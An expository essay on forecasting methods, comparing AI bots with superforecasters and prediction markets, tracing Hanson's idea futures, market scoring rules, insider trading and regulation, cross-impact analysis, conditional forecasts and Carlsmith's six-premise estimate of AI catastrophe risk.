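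Metaculus runs a test that avoids the first problem by asking professional forecasters new questions every season and hiding their forecasts from the bots. According to Wilson, the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 57% chance and a 70% chance. A gap of 0.26 is the difference between 69.8% and 70%, and it was far from statistically significant. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence against parity, but that lead had gone by 2026.

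Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. The live contests are stronger evidence of rough equality on short questions than ForecastBench is, because people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time.

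### Forecasting or repeating the price

ForecastBench gives entrants a market's recent price with each market question. An entrant could submit that price as its forecast and look quite skilled. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how a forecaster who only repeated the price shown would score on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Such a forecaster would score about 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own simple test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by repeating it.

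Dominus's headline result is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price "they were handed", and none demonstrably beat it. This overstates the case a little, because the calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the prompt. Entrants were not given the newer price, though those with web access could have looked it up.

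The claim that no entry beat the market price depends on a correction for luck. Among 527 entries, a few will look better than the market by chance, and none passed after Dominus corrected for this. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did pass the uncorrected test, and Dominus argues that it is fair to treat them separately because other people had already singled them out. That argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as the standard of comparison, than for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was leading on much of the same data.

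The superforecasters had seen market prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. They were still more accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 against its 0.100 on the 57 market questions that have resolved. The forecasting company Vaticinus similarly found in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) that the information leading models added to the price stayed close to zero across 25 rounds, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round available for them.

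More recent evidence for the human advantage is weaker. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Both scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska. The company did the scoring itself, and the races are not independent tests. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters were more confident than the market in Democrats who went on to win. Democrats did well nationally that year, so one correct judgement about the national mood could explain most of the difference.

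A forecast that is only as accurate as the market's can still be useful, because most questions have no market. The council will find no market price for its question about robots, so it needs to know how well an AI system forecasts when it has no existing forecast to copy. ForecastBench's market questions are a poor test of that. Metaculus's contests are a better one, because the bots cannot see the professionals' answers, though they may find related prices elsewhere.

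### Questions beyond the tournaments

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers it settled that AI systems are equal to or better than the best people on traditional questions. It is still unclear how far their skill declines on other kinds of questions, including those about AI itself. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Rough equality is consistent with their prediction, which only a clear and lasting AI lead would refute.

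Long-range questions raise the same difficulty for machines as for people. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two commercial systems whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance, the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster between 5% and 10%. The agreement is reassuring only if the three forecasts were independent, and those from the two language-model systems may not have been.

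Alexander also asked both systems for the chance of an American–Chinese treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement is paying to promote. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He did not give up on the treaty, and decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

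## Pooling forecasts through market prices

In a prediction market, forecasters decide how much their own opinions count by choosing how much money to risk, whereas in a tournament the organisers decide. Forecasters in a market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on the council renting robots this year sells for 32 cents, people read the price as a 32% chance. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to make 18 cents on each contract, and pushes the price up by buying. The AI systems on ForecastBench struggled to beat prices formed this way.

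### Hanson's idea futures

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward academics for telling a good story rather than for being right. He called peer review "just another popularity contest" in which people praise insiders and follow their fashions. He argued that when a scientific question mattered to policy, as with missile defence or the greenhouse effect, the media favoured scientists who exaggerated, and the public could not find out what most experts thought. His web page *Idea Futures*, first posted in 1996, makes the same complaint about pundits.

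His solution was to formalise the old custom of betting on disputes. In about 1651, physicians who used chemical remedies and were barred from teaching by the medical schools challenged those schools to a bet. The two sides would divide several hundred sick people by lot and treat half each, and the side with more funerals would pay 300 florins.

In Hanson's version, an author writes a claim and a judging organisation agrees to rule on it by a certain date. A bank then sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if the claim is true and the other worth $10 if it is false, so the bank takes no risk. Buyers keep the coupon they believe in and sell the other. The judges' fee comes out of the stakes, which gives traders a reason to sell before the judging date. Hanson expected most disputes to be settled by then, with coupon prices close to zero or $10 and few people still holding coupons.

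A small market may not hold enough money to pay a judge. Suppose it holds $10, the judge charges $5, and judges may take at most 10% of the stakes. The bank would gamble the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it won, 10% of the stakes would cover the judge's fee. If it lost, all the coupons would be worthless, so nobody would need a verdict. Judges could also give verdicts as percentages, and a better-funded panel could later hear an appeal.

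Hanson thought such markets could pay for research. In one of his examples, a foundation subsidises betting on the mass of the neutrino, which lets it choose the question without having to choose the researchers. A laboratory spends $300,000 on measuring the mass, bets against a high value while the result is still secret, then publishes it and sells its coupons for a profit of $400,000.

### Peer review, Delphi and Edward Leamer

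Hanson was therefore responding to peer review and to punditry, but he had come across Delphi. Both of his early papers cite the Delphi handbook that Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff edited in 1975. In 1990 he used it as evidence that people tend to agree once they see each other's opinions, and added that they often do so faster than decision theory can justify. In *Idea Futures*, a 1992 article for the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, he cited it as an example of people trying to invent new social institutions.

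These citations show that Hanson knew of the RAND tradition, but not that he got the idea of a market from it. He needed evidence that opinions on a scientific claim eventually converge, because otherwise nobody could settle a bet on it. Delphi supports this only weakly, because its panels often agreed within a few rounds without any new evidence, whereas Hanson's bets might depend on evidence that takes decades to arrive.

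A market works somewhat like a Delphi panel. Traders can be anonymous, they see a summary of the group's opinion in the price, and they can revise their own opinions as often as they like. Unlike a Delphi panelist, though, a trader who follows the group into a mistake loses money.

The economist Edward Leamer had published a very similar idea in 1986. He proposed that researchers announce in journals the prices at which they would buy and sell lottery tickets on events whose outcomes could eventually be settled. The gap between the two prices would narrow as evidence accumulated. Hanson recalls in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* that he came up with his idea independently in 1988 and found Leamer's a few years after he started publishing his own. He admired Leamer's scheme but did not see why researchers would set prices carefully if they could withdraw them at any time.

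### A market maker with a limited loss

A market on the council's question might have only a dozen traders, and someone who wanted to buy could wait days for a seller. In the 1992 article, Hanson proposed a simple automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price that depends on what it has already bought and sold. In the early 2000s he developed the idea into the logarithmic market scoring rule.

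The sponsor first chooses the liquidity, *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader who raises the price from *p* to *q* pays *b* × ln((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the event happens, the trader's profit is *b* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*). With a liquidity of 100, raising the price from 50% to 70% costs 100 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3), or about $51. The trader receives about 85 contracts, each of which pays $1 if the event happens.

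| | Price moves | Pays now | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% to 70% | $51 | gains $34 | loses $51 |
| Ben | 70% to 90% | $110 | gains $25 | loses $110 |
| Sponsor | | | loses $59 | gains $161 |

If the event happens, the sponsor owes the same $59 whether two people or twenty moved the price from 50% to 90%. This loss, which subsidizes people who improve the forecast, can't exceed 100 × ln 2, or about $69, even if traders push the price to 100%.

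The rule also rewards honesty. If Ana believes the chance is 70%, she can expect to gain about $8.20 by moving the price to 70%, but only $5.40 by moving it to 80%. The Brier score rewards honesty too, but in a tournament everyone who gives a good forecast gets a good score. Under Hanson's rule, traders earn money only by improving on the previous price, so nobody profits from repeating it.

### From Iowa to Polymarket

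The University of Iowa opened a market on the presidential election in 1988, before Hanson had published anything. Its record is among the best-known evidence for prediction markets. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from the five elections between 1988 and 2004 and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time (reported in Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*).

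This comparison favors the market, because a poll in June measures how people would vote in June, while traders can read that poll and allow for the changes that usually follow. When Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien adjusted the polls in a similar way in 2008, the polls did better than the Iowa prices.

Hanson's idea reached the public as a game built by a group in Calgary. It became the Foresight Exchange, a website where players bet play money on claims and could write their own. Hanson reported on his web page that it had over 1,500 players and 200 questions. He thought the odds were often too optimistic and expected a real-money market to do much better.

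The American defence research agency DARPA funded a more ambitious project, the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military conditions in the Middle East. The website's sample screens also mentioned an assassination and a missile attack. In July 2003 two senators denounced the project as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. People learned a good deal about the politics of such markets from the episode, but trading had never opened, so the project produced no evidence of how accurate they are.

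| Platform | Began | What forecasters stake | Who normally decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 1988 | Small sums of real money | The university |
| Foresight Exchange | mid-1990s | Play money | A judge named for each claim |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Nothing | Its staff |
| Polymarket | 2020 | Cryptocurrency | An outside system that lets people challenge a proposed outcome |
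| Kalshi | 2021 | Dollars | The exchange |
| Manifold | 2021 | Mainly play money | Usually whoever wrote the question |

Nobody trades on Metaculus, although people often call it a prediction market. The site combines forecasts by giving recent ones more weight, and someone who is very sure can't move the result by staking more. But forecasters also don't have to tie up money or find anyone who disagrees with them. Sarma and colleagues discuss markets and crowd forecasting platforms together, so a reader who sees a "market" date for AGI should check whether anyone could have lost money on it.

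### Markets against panels and scored polls

Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and Andreas Graefe compared Delphi with prediction markets in 2007, mostly by argument. They noted that markets run continuously and give people a reason to reveal what they believe. But markets need many participants and a clear outcome, and some people find it hard to express what they know as a price. Delphi is cheaper, works for questions without a clear outcome, and gives the reader reasons as well as a number. They concluded that organisations greatly underused Delphi.

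In an experiment published in 2011, Graefe and Armstrong divided 227 people among ordinary meetings, structured meetings, Delphi panels and prediction markets, with 11 groups for each method, and asked them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate on two questions and less accurate on none, while markets were less accurate on three and more accurate on none. Participants found the market the hardest method to use and liked it least.

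This evidence is useful for a council with twenty people and one afternoon, but less useful for judging large markets. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody had special information, whereas a market is supposed to reward people who know something that others don't. The traders in their study also had no time to look for information.

In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported a much larger test, run within the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a market or a poll in which participants gave probabilities and received Brier scores. Over two seasons and 261 events, the market price was more accurate than the plain average of the poll. But polls of people working in teams beat the market when the researchers combined the forecasts with the project's weighting formula. The advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open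 for a long time.

The traders competed for rank and did not risk their own money, which may have made the market less accurate. Even so, the experiment undermines the claim that a market is the only way to work out whose opinion deserves more weight. An organiser who has forecasters' scores from past questions can do this with a formula. A market has the advantage when no such scores exist, or when someone who is not on the organiser's list knows the answer.

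### Ten years for one dollar

Polymarket has offered monthly contracts on which company will have the best AI model, with a public leaderboard deciding the winner. Traders soon find out whether they were right. A contract on AGI may take ten years or more to resolve, so its price depends on interest rates as well as on traders' beliefs.

Suppose one contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years, and another pays $1 if it does not. At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about 61 cents, today. If the stake earns no interest, even a trader who is certain that AGI won't arrive should pay no more than 61 cents for the second contract. If enthusiasts are paying 39 cents for the first contract, the second costs 61 cents, so the sceptic has no reason to bet against them.

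The same calculation works for less extreme views. The table describes a trader who gives an event a 10% chance, could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and would hold the contract until it settles.

| Years until payment | Buys "yes" only below | Buys "no" only if "yes" costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 14 cents |
| 3 | 9 cents | 22 cents |
| 5 | 8 cents | 29 cents |
| 10 | 6 cents | 45 cents |

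The trader stays out when the market price is between the two prices. On a ten-year question, a price of 40 cents could therefore persist even if nearly everyone thought the chance was 10%.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months "no" traded at around 96 cents, which offered a return of about 4.2% for tying up money for most of the year. Traders could have been practically certain of "no" and still have seen better uses for their cash.

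To measure the effect, Gebele and Matthes looked at contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week without a large reversal later. These contracts tended to be cheaper when payment was further away. Correcting for the delay removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that some traders may have been unsure of the outcome, in which case the estimate of the discount is too high.

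Some people worried about questions that take a long time to resolve. Hanson replied that investors buy forty-year bonds without expecting to live another forty years, because they can sell them. But bonds pay interest, whereas a trader who sells a bet early makes money only if other traders have changed their minds by then. Hanson conceded that someone might push the price of a long-term bet in one direction and hold it there, hoping opponents would give up first.

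He had also proposed a better answer, which was to let traders stake shares or bonds that would keep earning a return while they waited. The bets in his 1992 article earn 7% a year. Among today's large platforms, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions only in October 2024, and Polymarket only in September 2025. According to Gebele and Matthes, Polymarket paid a fixed 4% on selected long-dated contracts. If a stake grew at 4% while other investments grew at 5%, the certain dollar in ten years would be worth about 91 cents instead of 61.

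It is too early to tell from the record of long-dated contracts what effect paying interest has, so Maresca simulated markets in which language models traded on events either four days or two years away. The longer wait made prices only 0.72 percentage points less accurate. Paying interest removed about 83% of this loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that the models put into the market from 17% to 62%.

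Maresca suggests that other researchers have overstated the problem. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 real markets on the Intrade exchange and found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Their figure may be too high, since people also know less about distant events. But the simulation is weak evidence against their figure, because the language models were trained on finance textbooks and had no living expenses to meet. The result on participation is more plausible, as it follows directly from making the investment more attractive.

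### Bets on a world without money worries

Hanson noticed another exception in 1990. Few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it, because they would hardly need the winnings. Bets on nuclear war have a similar problem, since the bank may not survive to pay.

Some people expect AGI to bring great wealth, and others expect it to kill everyone. Either belief makes a dollar after AGI worth less to them than a dollar now. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and values a dollar in that world at a tenth of a dollar in the other. Leaving interest aside, she should pay only about 9 cents for a contract on AGI. At that price, she thinks she is equally likely to lose 9 cents or win 91, and the 91 cents are worth about 9 to her.

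This pushes the price down, while the cost of waiting pushes low prices up towards 50 cents. Nobody has reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, because they depend on different things. The price of a contract on a distant AGI date is therefore a poor guide to the probability, though a change in the price may still show that opinion has changed if interest rates and the rules have stayed the same.

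The contract could pay out earlier, while money still matters, on some sign that AGI is close, such as a test result or a company's revenue. Such a contract is hard to word, because the sign may appear without AGI. Another approach is to look at existing financial markets. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI as a useful signal, since investors lose money if they are wrong. But a data centre can be a good investment without AGI, and a company's share price also depends on its competitors.

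Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates are a better sign of whether markets expect transformative AI soon. People who expect either riches or extinction have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates. The three concluded from the low rates of the time that markets did not expect AI to transform the world soon. Using interest rates avoids the problem of collecting winnings after AGI, but government debt, inflation and central banks also move those rates.

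### People who know the answer

Hanson did not worry much about insider trading in bets on scientific questions, such as the mass of a neutrino, because "nature has no insiders or employees". But an AI company has thousands of employees, and some of them know when its next model will come out or how that model scored on a test.

OpenAI dismissed an employee over trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *Wired* report that the employee had used confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not reveal the trades. According to Briefly's excerpt from the same report, the data firm Unusual Whales used signs such as account age and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. These signs can also fit a lucky newcomer, so the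 flagged positions are only leads for further investigation.

An insider is the ideal trader for someone who only wants an accurate forecast. If an employee who knows that a launch is three weeks away buys contracts, the price becomes a more accurate forecast. But the employer loses control of its secrets, and outsiders lose money. Outsiders who expect to face insiders every time may stop trading, which leaves the insiders with nobody to bet against. An employee with enough influence might also delay a launch to win a bet, and the market would then have made the launch less predictable.

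Insiders matter less in markets on when AGI will arrive, because nobody already knows the date. They may know this year's test results, but they disagree with each other about what will happen in ten years.

Enforcement against insider trading has begun, on AI and on other subjects. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 after he traded about $4,000 on the channel's videos with near-perfect success. In April 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, brought its first insider-trading case over a prediction market, against an army master sergeant. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) cites the complaint, along with criminal charges against a soldier for betting with classified information. *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues that traditional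 insider-trading law fits poorly on decentralised markets, where traders use pseudonyms, although anyone can inspect the record of trades.

### Moving the price and deciding the result

Manipulators, unlike insiders, are willing to lose money on bets to change what other people believe. In a market with a liquidity of 100, $51 is enough to raise the forecast from 50% to 70%, and a start-up seeking investors might consider that cheap. Raising the liquidity to 10,000 would increase the cost to about $5,100, but it would also increase the sponsor's maximum loss to about $6,900.

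Hanson argued that manipulating a market price attracts traders who correct it. In a story he told in 1992, a university secretly bets against an embarrassing theory and drives its price down to 2%. The money now at stake attracts speculators, who hire graduate students to check the calculations, and the price starts to recover. This works if somebody can check the claim and expects to be paid within a reasonable time. In a thin market about AGI in the 2040s, few people could check the claim, and even fewer would want to wait that long for payment. *ForesightFlow* adds that journalists and donors now use market odds as reference points, which increases the reward for distorting them.

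Traders can also dispute a market's outcome. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, and it becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours. After a challenge, the decision can go to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA, some of whom may have bet on the result. In 2025 traders bet large sums on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Many newspapers described what he wore to a NATO summit as a suit, but the UMA vote settled the market as "No".

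Bets on AGI will cause more trouble than the jacket did. Even careful resolution criteria leave room for argument, and traders on both sides have money at stake. Hanson's design offered some protection against such disputes. Traders would know who the judges were before betting, and the judges' pay could depend on whether an appeal upheld their verdict. The judges could also rule that a claim was 60% true, which would suit a system that does most office work well and some of it badly.

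### The rules at the end of 2026

When Hanson wrote his 1996 web page, approval for a new American futures market required an expensive review and a physical trading pit. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act later let exchanges list a contract after certifying for themselves that it was lawful. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act added a broad definition of "swap", a type of financial contract. Prediction markets and state gambling authorities are now in court over whether event contracts are swaps and how that would affect the states' powers.

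One of two rules the CFTC adopted in late 2026 requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Hanson made a similar proposal in 1990, that clearinghouses keep private records of every trade for criminal investigators. The CFTC's rule should make insiders easier to catch on regulated exchanges, though they could move to markets outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

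The other rule concerns which events people may bet on. In June the CFTC proposed a three-step test, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises. The CFTC would ask whether a contract is of the type the law covers, whether it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, and whether it is contrary to the public interest. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a final version on 4 December. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

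A contract on the release date of an AI model does not obviously involve any activity on the proposed list. A contract on whether terrorists will use AI to make a weapon clearly does, so an exchange could have trouble offering it. The Policy Analysis Market failed over the same kind of question. A government that wants to forecast such an attack can still ask a panel or run a scored poll, and given Atanasov's results, it need not assume that these methods are less accurate than a market.

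## Linking events and assumptions

A panel, a tournament or a market usually forecasts one event at a time. The 1964 automation panel gave separate dates for robot services and for a machine with an IQ above 150, although such a machine would surely have changed the prospects for robots. The council's question has the same problem, because households are much more likely to have a robot by 2031 if somebody first sells one small enough for an old flat. A panel that forecasts the two events separately may never compare its answers.

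In cross-impact analysis, forecasters estimate how one event would change the probability of others and adjust their forecasts accordingly. The naval officer Schindler describes the method in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979) as partly a response to criticism of Delphi.

### The Kaiser game and the 1968 program

Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that he and Helmer developed the method in 1966 and first used it in a game called Future. Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies as a promotion. Each card named a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects, for example that event 12 was now 10% more likely and event 53 was 15% less likely. Players could also invest in an event they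 wanted, though sometimes the best strategy was to invest in a different event that would make it more likely.

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague named Hayward turned the game into a computer program. Their method had five steps.

1. List the events that matter.
2. Give each event an initial probability of happening by a certain date.
3. For every pair, estimate whether one event would help or hinder the other, how strongly and after what delay, and enter the answers in a matrix.
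4. Have the program take the events in random order, except where one must precede another. It decides each event by comparing its probability with a random number. Whenever an event happens, the program adjusts the probabilities of those still undecided.
5. Repeat this a thousand times, count how often each event happens, and compare the result with its initial probability.

A planner could then raise the probability of one event, as if a government had funded it, and rerun the program to see what else changed.

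Gordon and Hayward used their own estimates in two demonstrations, one about the decision to deploy the Minuteman missile and one about future transport. In the transport example, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other new form of transport. The program calculated what their estimates implied together, but it had no other evidence about trains.

### One pair of forecasts in a hundred futures

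Let A be the event that a small enough robot goes on sale by 2029. Let B be the event that the council meets its target of 10% of households with a member over 75 having a robot that does both chores by 2031. The panel gives A a 40% chance, B a 50% chance, and B an 80% chance if A happens. The panel's answers imply the following for 100 possible futures.

| | B happens | B does not happen | Total |
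|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| A does not happen | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The panel's estimates also determine B's chance without A. B happens in 50 futures, and 32 of them include A, so the other 18 must be among the 60 futures without A, which gives a chance of 30%. In symbols, P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A), or 0.5 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3. If the panel says 50% for B without A, it contradicts its own estimate of 50% for B overall, because B's overall chance would then be 62%.

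The initial probabilities of two events can rule out some answers about how likely one is given the other. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance. They must happen together in at least 10 and at most 50 futures out of 100, so the first event's chance given the second has to be between 17% and 83%. When a panel's answers break such a limit, only its members can say which answer was wrong. Gordon considers what they learn from this one of the method's main benefits.

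The first program did not check for such contradictions. It also left the other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen. If it always decided A before B, B would keep its 50% chance in the futures without A, and its final probability could rise to as much as 60%. That rise was correct if the panel members had meant 50% as B's chance in a world without small robots, because the program then added the chance that such robots would appear. If the members had already allowed for that chance, the program counted it twice.

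The formula was also too restrictive. It changed a probability *p* to *p* + *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *s* ran from −1 for the strongest hindrance to +1 for the strongest help. It could raise a 50% probability to at most 75%, so it could not have produced the council's 80%. It could raise a 20% probability only to 36%, even if the event that had just happened made the other nearly certain.

### Three repairs and a growing matrix

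Selwyn Enzer, who worked with Gordon at the Institute for the Future, replaced the formula with odds. If A raises B's chance from 50% to 80%, B's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so A multiplies them by four. If another event has already cut B's chance to 20%, or odds of 1:4, A brings it back to 50%. Enzer also allowed for events that fail to happen. He assumed that the experts had the direction of an effect right, so when their estimates clashed, his program kept that direction and changed the figures as little as possible.

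Murray Turoff, who also designed the policy Delphi, published a different fix in 1972. Turoff and Bañuls (2011) explain in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis* that many of the events can happen only once, so nobody can infer their probability from a history of similar cases. Turoff instead asked people to suppose that one event was certain to happen, or certain not to, and to say how that changed their probability estimates for the others. A computer converted the answers into log odds, which it could add together, and showed people the consequences so they could revise their estimates until satisfied. It also calculated how much influence the model left to unlisted events.

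Turoff's formula does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. For the council's figures, it gives B a 28% chance without A, but the rules require 30%. Turoff and Bañuls accept this because they think of the estimates as judgements about causes, which need not obey those rules. Mitchell and Tydeman, two critics whom Schindler cites, found that people often heard the question as "if A happens first, how likely is B?" They argued that researchers should instead keep the rules and state the time order in the question.

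In 1974 Duperrin and the French futurist Michel Godet developed a third repair, called SMIC. Experts estimate each event's initial probability, then its probability if another event happens and if it does not. The program considers every combination of events, which for two events means both, only A, only B or neither. It looks for probabilities for these combinations that add up to 100% and come as close as possible to the experts' estimates. The results are always coherent, but there may be no expert who believes them, and the experts lose the chance to find out why they contradicted themselves.

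None of these repairs saves much work. Each of *n* events can affect the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*² − *n* judgements. Ten events need 90 judgements and forty need 1,560. With that many, Gordon writes, "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Experts who spent 19 seconds on a Delphi item would need more than eight hours to make 1,560 judgements at the same pace.

Leaving out impossible influences reduces the number of estimates a little. Turoff's 18-event model of software projects needed about 196 estimates rather than several hundred, because some events were starting conditions that nothing later could affect and others were outcomes that affected nothing else. Even a full matrix covers only pairs of events, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination. For example, a small robot and a council rental scheme might each have little effect alone but a large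 effect together. Asking about every group of three would take far more judgements.

Gordon acknowledges a more basic weakness. At least some uses of the method rest on the assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones, which nobody had proved.

### Conditional questions and what an answer is worth

AI forecasters ask conditional questions too, though usually only a few at a time. Metaculus lets users forecast an event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it does not. When the condition is settled, the site scores one forecast and cancels the other. Anyone can use the arithmetic in the table above to check the pair against the unconditional forecasts for the two events. A forecast that depends on a condition with a 5% chance will be scored only about one time in twenty, so such forecasts are hard to judge from results.

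Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts because officials cannot learn from a bare probability whether their decisions would change it. They suggest asking how timelines would differ under different investments or diplomatic strategies. Such forecasts are open to the confusion that Mitchell and Tydeman found in the 1970s. Suppose forecasters give a serious AI accident a 30% chance if Congress passes a strict safety law and a 10% chance if it does not. They may expect Congress to pass it only if there are alarming signs, in which case the figures are sensible even if the law makes accidents less likely. An official who read the figures as the effect of the law would wrongly conclude that it makes accidents more likely.

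Forecasters also have to choose which conditions to ask about. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this with conditional trees, simplified diagrams in which each branch is a possible answer to an earlier question and carries a new probability for the final one. Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about the danger from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the average question from the trees was nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The result depends on eight people's guesses about how they would revise their estimates, and they might not revise them that way once they knew the answers.

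The institute measures how informative a question is by its value of information. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. In the council's example, B starts at 50%, with an entropy of 1. If A happens, B is at 80%, with an entropy of 0.72, and if A does not happen, B is at 30%, with an entropy of 0.88. A has a 40% chance of happening, so the expected entropy is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.82, and the value of learning whether A happens is about 0.18.

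A condition with a larger effect can be worth much less if it is unlikely. Suppose a free national robot scheme would raise B to 99% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Its value is about 0.009, a twentieth of A's, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn that the scheme is not coming. By this measure, the council should investigate small robots first.

Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose such questions for 293 Polymarket contracts, and used the contracts' prices to measure how much each answer changed traders' opinions. The best of the models, which date from early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. The value of a model's questions had a correlation of 0.90 with its general ability. Their review of earlier work traces the measure to research on information and on the usefulness of questions, and does not mention cross-impact analysis.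 A conditional tree resembles Gordon's matrix, but the review does not show that one came from the other.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In a well-known 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used a single chain of conditional probabilities, dividing the argument into six premises and estimating the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

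| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
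| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's multiplication is correct, and readers can see which premises they disagree with. His reviewers used the same premises and reached overall estimates from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 77%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to over 10%.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the main danger of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump's nomination does not by itself prove that 2% was unreasonable, but a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of clearing the sixth should be much higher than 50%.

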